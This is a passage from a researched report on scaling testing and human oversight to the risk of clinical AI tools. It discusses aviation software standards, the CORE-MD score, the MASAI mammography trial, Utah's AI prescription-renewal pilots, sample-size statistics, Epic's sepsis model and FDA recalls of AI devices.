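Going from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, but only three more require independence. Going from B to A adds just two objectives, but 12 more require independence. Moving up a level therefore mostly adds work at the bottom of the scale and checks by different people at the top. This makes sense if errors correlate, because a developer who misunderstood a requirement will probably misunderstand it again when testing the code.

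Testing also gets deeper from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If an alarm should sound only when a patient's glucose is low and the patient is asleep, testers at level A need one case where both conditions are true, one where only the low glucose condition is true, and one where only the sleep condition is true.

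These measures don't transfer well to machine learning. A neural network does much the same arithmetic for every patient, so one test case could run nearly every line of its code and reveal almost nothing about whether the doses are right.

A more general criticism is that meeting objectives does not measure how often software fails. RTCA itself warns in the standard that a software level does not imply a failure rate. In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, John McDermid (2001) objected that little evidence linked the processes that standards prescribe to the safety of the resulting software. Defenders can point to airliners' excellent safety record, but it cannot show which of the 71 objectives contributed to it, or whether careful companies would have done as well without them.

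Aviation regulators have a good reason, though, to accept a list of completed objectives instead of a measured failure rate. They want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and testing one system for that long would take 114,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The argument is much weaker for an insulin function, because a hospital that wants fewer than one severe error in a thousand doses can test for that with a few thousand cases.

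Choosing the right number of checks also depends on getting the original grade right. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major", two steps below catastrophic. MCAS then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The software largely did what its requirements specified, so more code testing would probably not have helped, but a higher grade would have drawn more scrutiny to the requirements.

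### The CORE-MD score

Medicine has nothing as settled as DO-178C for deciding how much clinical evidence an AI product needs. The most detailed European proposal came in 2025 from CORE-MD, an EU-funded consortium on the evaluation of medical devices. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation*, propose adding up points for four questions:

| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
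|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is the patient's situation? | Non-serious | Serious | Critical |
| What does the output do? | Informs | Drives management | Diagnoses or treats |
| How widely has the maker tested it? | Broad external validation | Narrow external validation | Internal validation only |
| Can people understand and oversee it? | Easily | With difficulty | Not at all |

The total runs from 4 to 12. The first two questions come from the IMDRF matrix, and together they give the clinical performance score. The maker should do an extended clinical evaluation before release if that score is 5 or more, or if that score plus the points for testing is 6 or more. These thresholds prevent a good result on one question from hiding a bad one on another. For a product with the full 12 points, the evaluation would probably include a randomised trial. Products with low scores could reach the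 market with less evidence, provided the maker collects more afterwards.

The flu reminder gets 2 clinical points, so it avoids the extended evaluation even if its maker tested it only on its own data. The tablet renewal gets 3 or 4, depending on whether the patient's kidneys make the situation serious. At 4 points, the maker can avoid the extended evaluation only by validating the function externally across a broad range of hospitals, equipment and patient groups. The insulin function gets 6 if the grader considers the situation critical and the dose a treatment, and then no amount of testing on stored data can replace the extended evaluation. If the grader follows IMDRF's milder example of the mealtime calculator, the insulin function gets 4.

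Under this scheme, unlike those in the previous section, the maker can lower the score by producing evidence. Testing its renewal function at ten more hospitals teaches a company something about the function, which changing "drives" to "informs" in its documents does not. A plan to have a human check the output doesn't lower the score. Rademakers and colleagues argue that such a check depends too much on the reviewer's unknown expertise, and that nobody yet has rigorous methods to ensure that explanations help people recognise bad advice. Their position is nearly the opposite of COCIR's, which proposes lowering a product's class when professionals oversee it. Rademakers and colleagues also advise scoring a product by its most critical possible use, because hospitals may drift away from the declared one.

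The question about oversight is harder to apply than it looks, because the answer depends on the model's task. Rademakers and colleagues give the best mark to an opaque program that outlines an organ on a scan, since a doctor can see at once whether the line follows the organ's edge, without knowing how the program drew it. A doctor can't check an insulin dose this way, so the same kind of model could get 1 point for the scan and 3 for the dose.

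Adding up the points also treats a step in transparency as equal to a step from serious to critical illness, and nobody has shown that they are equal. The proposal rests on expert agreement. In a two-round survey of 33 and then 26 experts, 80% supported using a score to guide evidence requirements. The score has no official status, and Rademakers and colleagues say researchers should now evaluate the approach scientifically.

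### The MASAI mammography trial

The best test so far of scaling human checks to an AI's estimate of risk comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

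According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group than with double reading. Double reading takes two readings per examination, so the AI group must have needed about 1.12, with roughly one examination in eight going to a second radiologist.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good measure of what the readers missed, although some of the tumours will have grown after the screening. The analysis excluded 19 women, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

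| Result | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers would accept AI support as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit was an increase of 18%, so the result passed narrowly. The 12% reduction described in news reports is the best single estimate, but it amounts to about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce.

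The gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031). It comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, while the number of interval cancers differed by only 11. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that would never have harmed the woman, a known problem in screening, and two years of follow-up is too short to show how many. Encouragingly, the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these numbers only descriptively.

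So radiologists did 44% less reading, and screening did not get noticeably worse. That is strong evidence for this way of working, at least in Sweden, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It is weaker evidence for scaling checks to risk, because the software was used to set how many radiologists read each examination and also to mark suspicious findings for them. The marks could have improved detection enough to hide some harm from removing the second reader. To separate the two effects, researchers would need another group in which two radiologists read every examination with the marks.

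The other limit is that the AI being checked determines how much checking it gets. If the software misses a tumour and gives the examination a score of 3, the case that most needs a second radiologist doesn't get one. In MASAI, one radiologist still read every examination, which limited the harm. A clinic could limit it further by sending a random 5% of low-scoring examinations to a second reader. This would shrink the workload reduction only from 44% to about 42%, and it would show how often the software's low scores are wrong.

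### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah is testing a scheme that eventually removes the human reader from most cases. The telehealth company Doctronic has built an AI system that renews existing prescriptions, much like the tablet renewal in the hospital assistant. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

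A patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or the old label. The system looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the system determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can authorise a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled substances.

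Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, so the pilot does not cover insulin. But the list includes glipizide, a diabetes tablet that, like insulin, can cause dangerously low blood sugar. It also includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and other painkillers that are not controlled substances, so some press reports are wrong to say that the pilot excludes pain drugs.

The system must escalate a case to a physician if it falls outside guidelines, looks complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Otherwise, the amount of human review depends on how many patients have already used the system. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft"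 in the title, sets out three phases:

- In phase one, a physician reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

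Sources disagree about whether the 250 reviews apply to each class of medication or to the system as a whole. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives a similar account. The agreement counts the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and provides no separate count for each class. Its drug list has nine classes, so the version in the press would require about 2,250 reviews before the system could act alone.

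The list has 192 drugs, from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding if the dose is wrong or another drug interacts with it. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug, and perhaps none for apixaban. Even if all 250 reviews found no errors, a rare but dangerous fault could remain. All 192 drugs go through the same phases, so the pilot reduces checks as experience grows but hardly scales them to risk. The pilot could easily move vitamin E to phase three early while physicians keep reviewing every apixaban renewal in advance.

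Phase three involves little checking for the riskier drugs. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are dangerous. If physicians review a random 5%, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten, and if they review 10%, the chance is about 35%. A monthly review can also come too late, because a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it. As in MASAI, the AI largely determines which cases get more attention, but here a renewal that it wrongly classifies as routine will usually reach the pharmacy without a physician seeing it. The pharmacist, who knows that the renewal came from an AI, is then the last person who can stop it.

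The agreement adds another check, in which a language model reviews all patient interactions. This could catch a question that the system failed to ask. But the review is part of Doctronic's own monitoring software, and the agreement doesn't require a model from another company or a test of whether both models miss the same errors.

### The first five months, and who reviewed them

Utah published the first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, physicians would agree with about 65 renewals, want more information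 for six or seven, and consider about nine escalations overly cautious.

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that for 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. That figure makes the system look better than it should, because the second review could raise it but not lower it. Nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, so any wrong approvals still counted as appropriate. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician who did not know what the first had decided.

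The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer needs good results to reach the next phase. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new heart medicine and no record showed it, the physician would probably miss it too. The patient's full medical record could provide a partly independent source. Utah weighed whether to make access to that record a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

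Earlier, after about three months, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that, by Doctronic's own analysis, the disagreements between the AI and clinicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the state considers them unlikely to harm typical users. The state acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

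### The medical board's objections and the newer pilots

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it started, and argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new interactions and to consider whether the dose still suits the patient. The state refused the next day. It replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that the system would have to show consistent safety before phase two could start.

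That is a good answer about phase one, but the board was worried about what comes after it. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raises the same concern about phased pilots in general, in which human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the law professor Mello criticised the limited evidence from before the launch and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. She also noted that patients often see a doctor because a prescription has run out, and the doctor uses the visit to check other things. A reviewer who asks only whether each renewal was correct would miss the loss of those other checks.

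Utah has since answered some of these criticisms. It has removed two drugs from the list, and Fierce Healthcare reported that by August the state had begun an independent review of the results and set up a joint working group with the board, and that the pilot was still in phase one. The same article describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires review of every decision for 1,000 patients. The plan may have changed, since the state can amend the protocol in writing. Unless the state publishes an amendment, the signed text is the better guide.

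In October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's by writing new prescriptions, though only for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review Nolla's prescriptions before they are issued for the first 100 patients, review them weekly after they are issued for the next 400, and then check at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness will need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

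These terms are better than Doctronic's, but they also show how loosely Utah has tied checks to risk. One hundred patients for eight acne treatments is an average of 12.5 advance reviews per drug, compared with 1.3 for Doctronic's list. Starting a treatment requires more judgement than renewing one, which justifies part of the gap. Still, the most likely harm from Nolla's products is red or peeling skin, while Doctronic's list includes apixaban and gets about a tenth as many advance reviews per drug.

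## Testing whether the recommendations are right

Physician reviews like Utah's are outcome checks, and the number of cases in an outcome check limits how low an error rate it can show. An evaluator has to know what error rate the hospital will tolerate before choosing that number.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital will accept the insulin function only if fewer than 1 in 100 of its doses are seriously wrong. If p is the true share of wrong doses, the chance that a randomly chosen dose is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n such doses are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, a run of 100 doses would contain no errors 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length proves little. Statisticians usually ask for a run so long that a function at the limit would get through it by luck only 5% of the time:

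(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 0.01, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If an evaluator checks 299 doses and finds no errors, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong. The table also shows how long a pharmacist would need to review the cases at 15 minutes each, and how long a hospital would take to produce them at 50 doses a day.

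| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all correct | Reviewing time | Time to collect the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 hours | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 749 hours | 60 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7,489 hours | 600 days |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule: if researchers see no events in n patients, the upper 95% limit on the event rate is about 3/n. Drug researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller with 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems among such patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A hospital may also need a comparison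 group, because doctors sometimes prescribe wrong insulin doses too, and the hospital will want to know whether the function makes such errors less often.

The formula applies only to a test with no errors. If the evaluator finds one wrong dose, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100 takes 473 cases instead of 299. The evaluator should decide in advance how many errors to allow, because adding cases until the result looks good reduces the confidence level below 95%.

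A short test can also reject a good function. If the insulin function's true error rate is 1 in 200, half the tolerated rate, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 doses. A maker with a good product therefore has a reason to pay for a longer test that allows a few errors.

### Why the gravest recommendations are the hardest to test

The number of cases a hospital must review grows in proportion to the safety it wants to show. It might tolerate one wrong flu reminder in 20, which it can check with 59 cases. For insulin, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a seriously wrong dose about every three weeks, so the hospital might reasonably insist on no more than 1 in 10,000. The evaluation team from the first section, with its 300 hours a year, would need 25 years to review enough cases to show that.

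Software engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and there is no other evidence about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours before it fails. For an even chance of a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants to claim a million must in effect have believed the program was that reliable before the test began.

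Testing can take too long even when many copies run at once. Butler and Finelli, whose argument about testing aircraft software appears in the previous section, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception that seems to fit medicine. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they can run centuries' worth of inputs in about 16 months. The insulin function also receives inputs infrequently, and a computer could calculate 29,956 doses from stored records very quickly. But someone must still determine whether each answer is correct, as Butler and Finelli note, and for insulin this takes nearly all the time.

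A good record with earlier products is unlikely to make up for a short test when a product's errors can kill. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much such a record is worth. If a development method has produced n successful products and no failures, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose eight previous products all met their safety targets would get 90%, and a one-in-ten chance of missing the target is far too high for a product that can kill. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure such resemblance in software.

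Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least some meaningful cases, and that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. An insulin function with a target of 1 in 1,000 is probably such a case, because 749 hours of reviewing is a lot of work but possible.

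### Reviewers, patients and the standard of correctness

The numbers in the table apply only if the reviewer notices every error. Finding no errors in 250 cases, the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's pilot, would show only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. If the reviewers miss half of all errors, the limit doubles to about 2.4%, because at that rate they would notice errors in only 1.2% of cases. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would then need 5,990 cases with no errors found, instead of 2,995. It can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some, as with the two pharmacists in the previous section.

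The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 299 doses come from 30 patients, about ten from each. If the function handles a patient's kidney disease incorrectly in one dose, it will probably make the same error in the next. If errors in the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, a standard adjustment divides the sample size by 5.5. The 299 doses then give about as much information as 54 independent ones, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 5%. An evaluator with time for 299 reviews should therefore review one dose from each of 299 patients.

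These patients should resemble those the hospital will use the function for. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A test with no errors on adults who eat normal meals provides almost no evidence about patients on tube feeding. The model must also stay the same, since the formula uses a single p for every case.

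The hardest requirement to meet is a trustworthy standard of correctness. The evaluator could compare the 24 units with the dose a diabetes specialist would give, but another specialist might prefer 20. The evaluator could also use the woman's blood sugar the next morning, which seems more objective but also depends on what she ate. In a silent trial, she receives the doctor's dose, so her blood sugar is only indirect evidence of what 24 units would have done. Alternatively, two specialists could set an acceptable range for each patient before they see the recommendation, and the evaluator could count only doses outside that range as errors. The error rate would then depend partly on how wide they make the ranges.

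### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

A developer can meet most of these requirements at its own hospital and still learn little about how well its system would work at others. Other hospitals admit different patients, use different laboratory equipment and order tests at different times. External validation tests whether these differences make the system less accurate. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can quickly cause organs to fail.

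Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of them involved sepsis.

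The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

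Patient Safety Solutions reports that the sepsis model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the stays with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 stays, staff would receive alerts for about 180 patients, about 22 of whom had sepsis. They would receive no alert for another 44 patients with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from a disagreement over what counts as sepsis. The researchers used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare, whereas Epic's definition relied on treatment for sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says its definition rested on billing codes and was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both AUCs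 could therefore be correct, each for its own definition of sepsis. A hospital that wants to treat sepsis earlier needs the AUC based on the researchers' definition.

The model also counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Price (2022) suggests in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* that this may be one reason for its poor results. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order may be accurate but comes too late to help.

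Results outside Michigan's health system varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs for the first version from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that read only the study with the highest AUC would have had good published evidence for buying the model.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the fixed formula with a more flexible model that hospitals train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four US health systems. They used 227,091 patient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025 and collected the scores as the model produced them in daily use. They also ran the first version silently in the background to compare the two on the same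 patients.

The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
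| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have many more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14.

Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

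Staff who want to know which patients will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert can prompt those orders, which helps make the alert look correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

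External validation showed that Epic's first model was weak, and a better one followed. But publishing the results did not remove the first model from use. Epic said that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

### Sampling, drift and updates after release

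Many tools get no outside checks except those done once they are in use. Price points out that hospitals and insurers build AI systems for themselves, and that these rarely go through FDA review. In 2022, the same seemed true of AI tools from record-system companies such as Epic. Price argues for evaluating a tool's quality where it is used, with government help for hospitals that lack the staff to do it.

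A hospital that can't review every output can review a random sample, but a small sample can easily miss a small number of errors, as with Utah's monthly reviews. If ten of the insulin function's 1,500 doses in a month are seriously wrong and a pharmacist reviews a random 10%, she has a 35% chance of seeing none of the ten. She would need to review about 26% of the doses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the function makes ten errors every month and she keeps reviewing 10%, the chance of seeing none falls to about 4% after three months, but by then 30 patients have had a wrong dose.

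She will probably find more errors if she chooses some cases for their risk, for example by using 100 of her 150 reviews on the largest dose changes. She should still pick the other 50 at random, because she can learn little about how often ordinary doses are wrong from errors found among unusual ones.

The function can also get worse without any change to its code, which engineers call drift. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) recommends that regulators watch for two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the ward begins to admit patients on tube feeding. In concept drift, the right answer for the same inputs changes, for example because the hospital switches to a faster-acting insulin.

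Random sampling detects drift slowly. If a new glucose meter raises the function's error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a pharmacist who reviews five of the 50 daily doses will wait an average of 20 days to see the first error. By then, nurses will have received about ten wrong recommendations. The hospital could notice the problem sooner by tracking the average glucose reading, since a sudden jump on the day the new meter arrives would show up without reviewing any doses. This method detects only changes in the inputs. If the hospital switched to a different insulin, the readings might look normal until patients started to get worse.

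Updates raise a harder problem because, strictly speaking, the evidence for the old version doesn't apply to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another of any size, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be running the program for a long time without seeing a failure. If the maker updates the function every month, a hospital that needs 60 days to collect its cases will never finish testing any version.

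It could instead keep a set of old cases with agreed answers and run each new version on them. This test takes little time because specialists have already judged the cases, and it would catch many serious mistakes. But the patients in the set never change, so the test can't reveal drift, and a developer who has seen the cases can tune the model to them.

Even a clear improvement in the software can make care worse. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example of a monitor that warns doctors when a patient is about to become unstable. A new version gives the warning 15 minutes earlier, with no more false alarms. Doctors who look at the patient at that point and see nothing wrong may start to ignore the warnings. A test on stored records can't detect this because it involves no doctors.

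Incident reports can reveal such problems, since they come from people who use the product. But someone has to recognise an error and report it, and a nurse who sees low blood sugar in a diabetic patient may not suspect the software. Reports also don't show how common errors are. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators advise against calculating the frequency of side effects from voluntary reports. If the hospital receives three reports about insulin doses in a year, there could have been three errors or 300.

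### Recalls of AI devices

Few AI devices on the US market have public evidence that they help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three to trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Their search relied partly on links in FDA documents, so it could have missed trials that other researchers ran. They caution that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that the FDA's oversight was poor, since the agency monitors devices in ways the public can't see.

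Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a test on new patients. If such tests matter, devices without them should have more problems later, and two research groups have used recalls to check whether they do.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the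 type of company, the year and the medical specialty.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar difference in the raw numbers but a much weaker one after adjustment. They studied 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
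| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After the researchers accounted for other device features, missing information raised the estimated recall rate by only 39%, with a 95% credible interval from a 16% decrease to a 252% increase. The abstract reports an increased likelihood of recall, but the researchers required only an 80% probability of an increase to call it an association. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one.

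Whether the product included hardware was a stronger predictor of recall. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some of those recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI, so the headline numbers are weaker evidence about software like the insulin function than they appear.

Together, these studies give some reason to think that untested devices fail more often. They can't show that testing would have prevented the failures, because a company that skips clinical studies may also be careless in other ways.

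Recalls are also a poor measure of how often recommendations are wrong. A company can't recall a product until somebody discovers a fault, so a faulty device that no one checks may never be recalled. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, although an update is the obvious way to correct a faulty program. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies may also have more customers to find faults and more staff to handle recalls, so some of the difference may reflect better detection.

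Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and an FDA database of incident reports, and found nothing that matched 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A hospital that relied on these reporting systems would have had no warning about those 22 devices before their makers recalled them.

### Monitoring after release and testing before it

One argument for shifting effort to the period after release is that early tests miss drift and changes in staff behaviour, which appear only in use. Early tests also cannot supply tens of thousands of cases, whereas 100 hospitals that each receive 50 insulin recommendations a day will together receive 30,000 in six days. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, adds that delay can keep lifesaving devices from patients and that heavy costs favour rich hospitals. The report proposes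 keeping the FDA's existing review but concentrating extra monitoring on AI whose output is unpredictable and could do real harm. For some devices, makers would repeat the original tests at lengthening intervals. For others, hospitals would pool error counts in a shared registry without sharing patients' records.

Pooling is a good idea because it would reveal faults that each hospital sees too rarely to recognise. But Paragon's way of choosing devices has a serious gap. It defines unpredictable AI as software that can give different outputs for the same input, yet consistent software can still be wrong about most of the patients at a new hospital. Epic's first sepsis model, which Paragon itself cites as an infamous failure, used a fixed formula, so the same record would always have produced the same score. The model would apparently have escaped both kinds of extra monitoring.

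The plan would also rely on makers and hospitals taking part voluntarily. Paragon expects fear of lawsuits to motivate them, and it notes that the FDA has limited authority and too few staff to expand monitoring much by itself. But that fear could also discourage a hospital from taking part if it worries that a record of errors will end up in court.

The main argument for testing first is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. If the insulin function's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, those 30,000 recommendations will include about 30 seriously wrong doses. Early test results are also easier to act on, because hospitals come to depend on the tools they use. In the second sepsis study, for example, the researchers would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed a working model for patient care and couldn't switch the alerts off.

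Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators could either require a test on new patients before release or issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. An expiring clearance would put the burden of proof on the maker, so a regulator with few staff could act without first having to prove harm. If the FDA had reviewed the first sepsis model, an expiring clearance might also have taken it out of use sooner.

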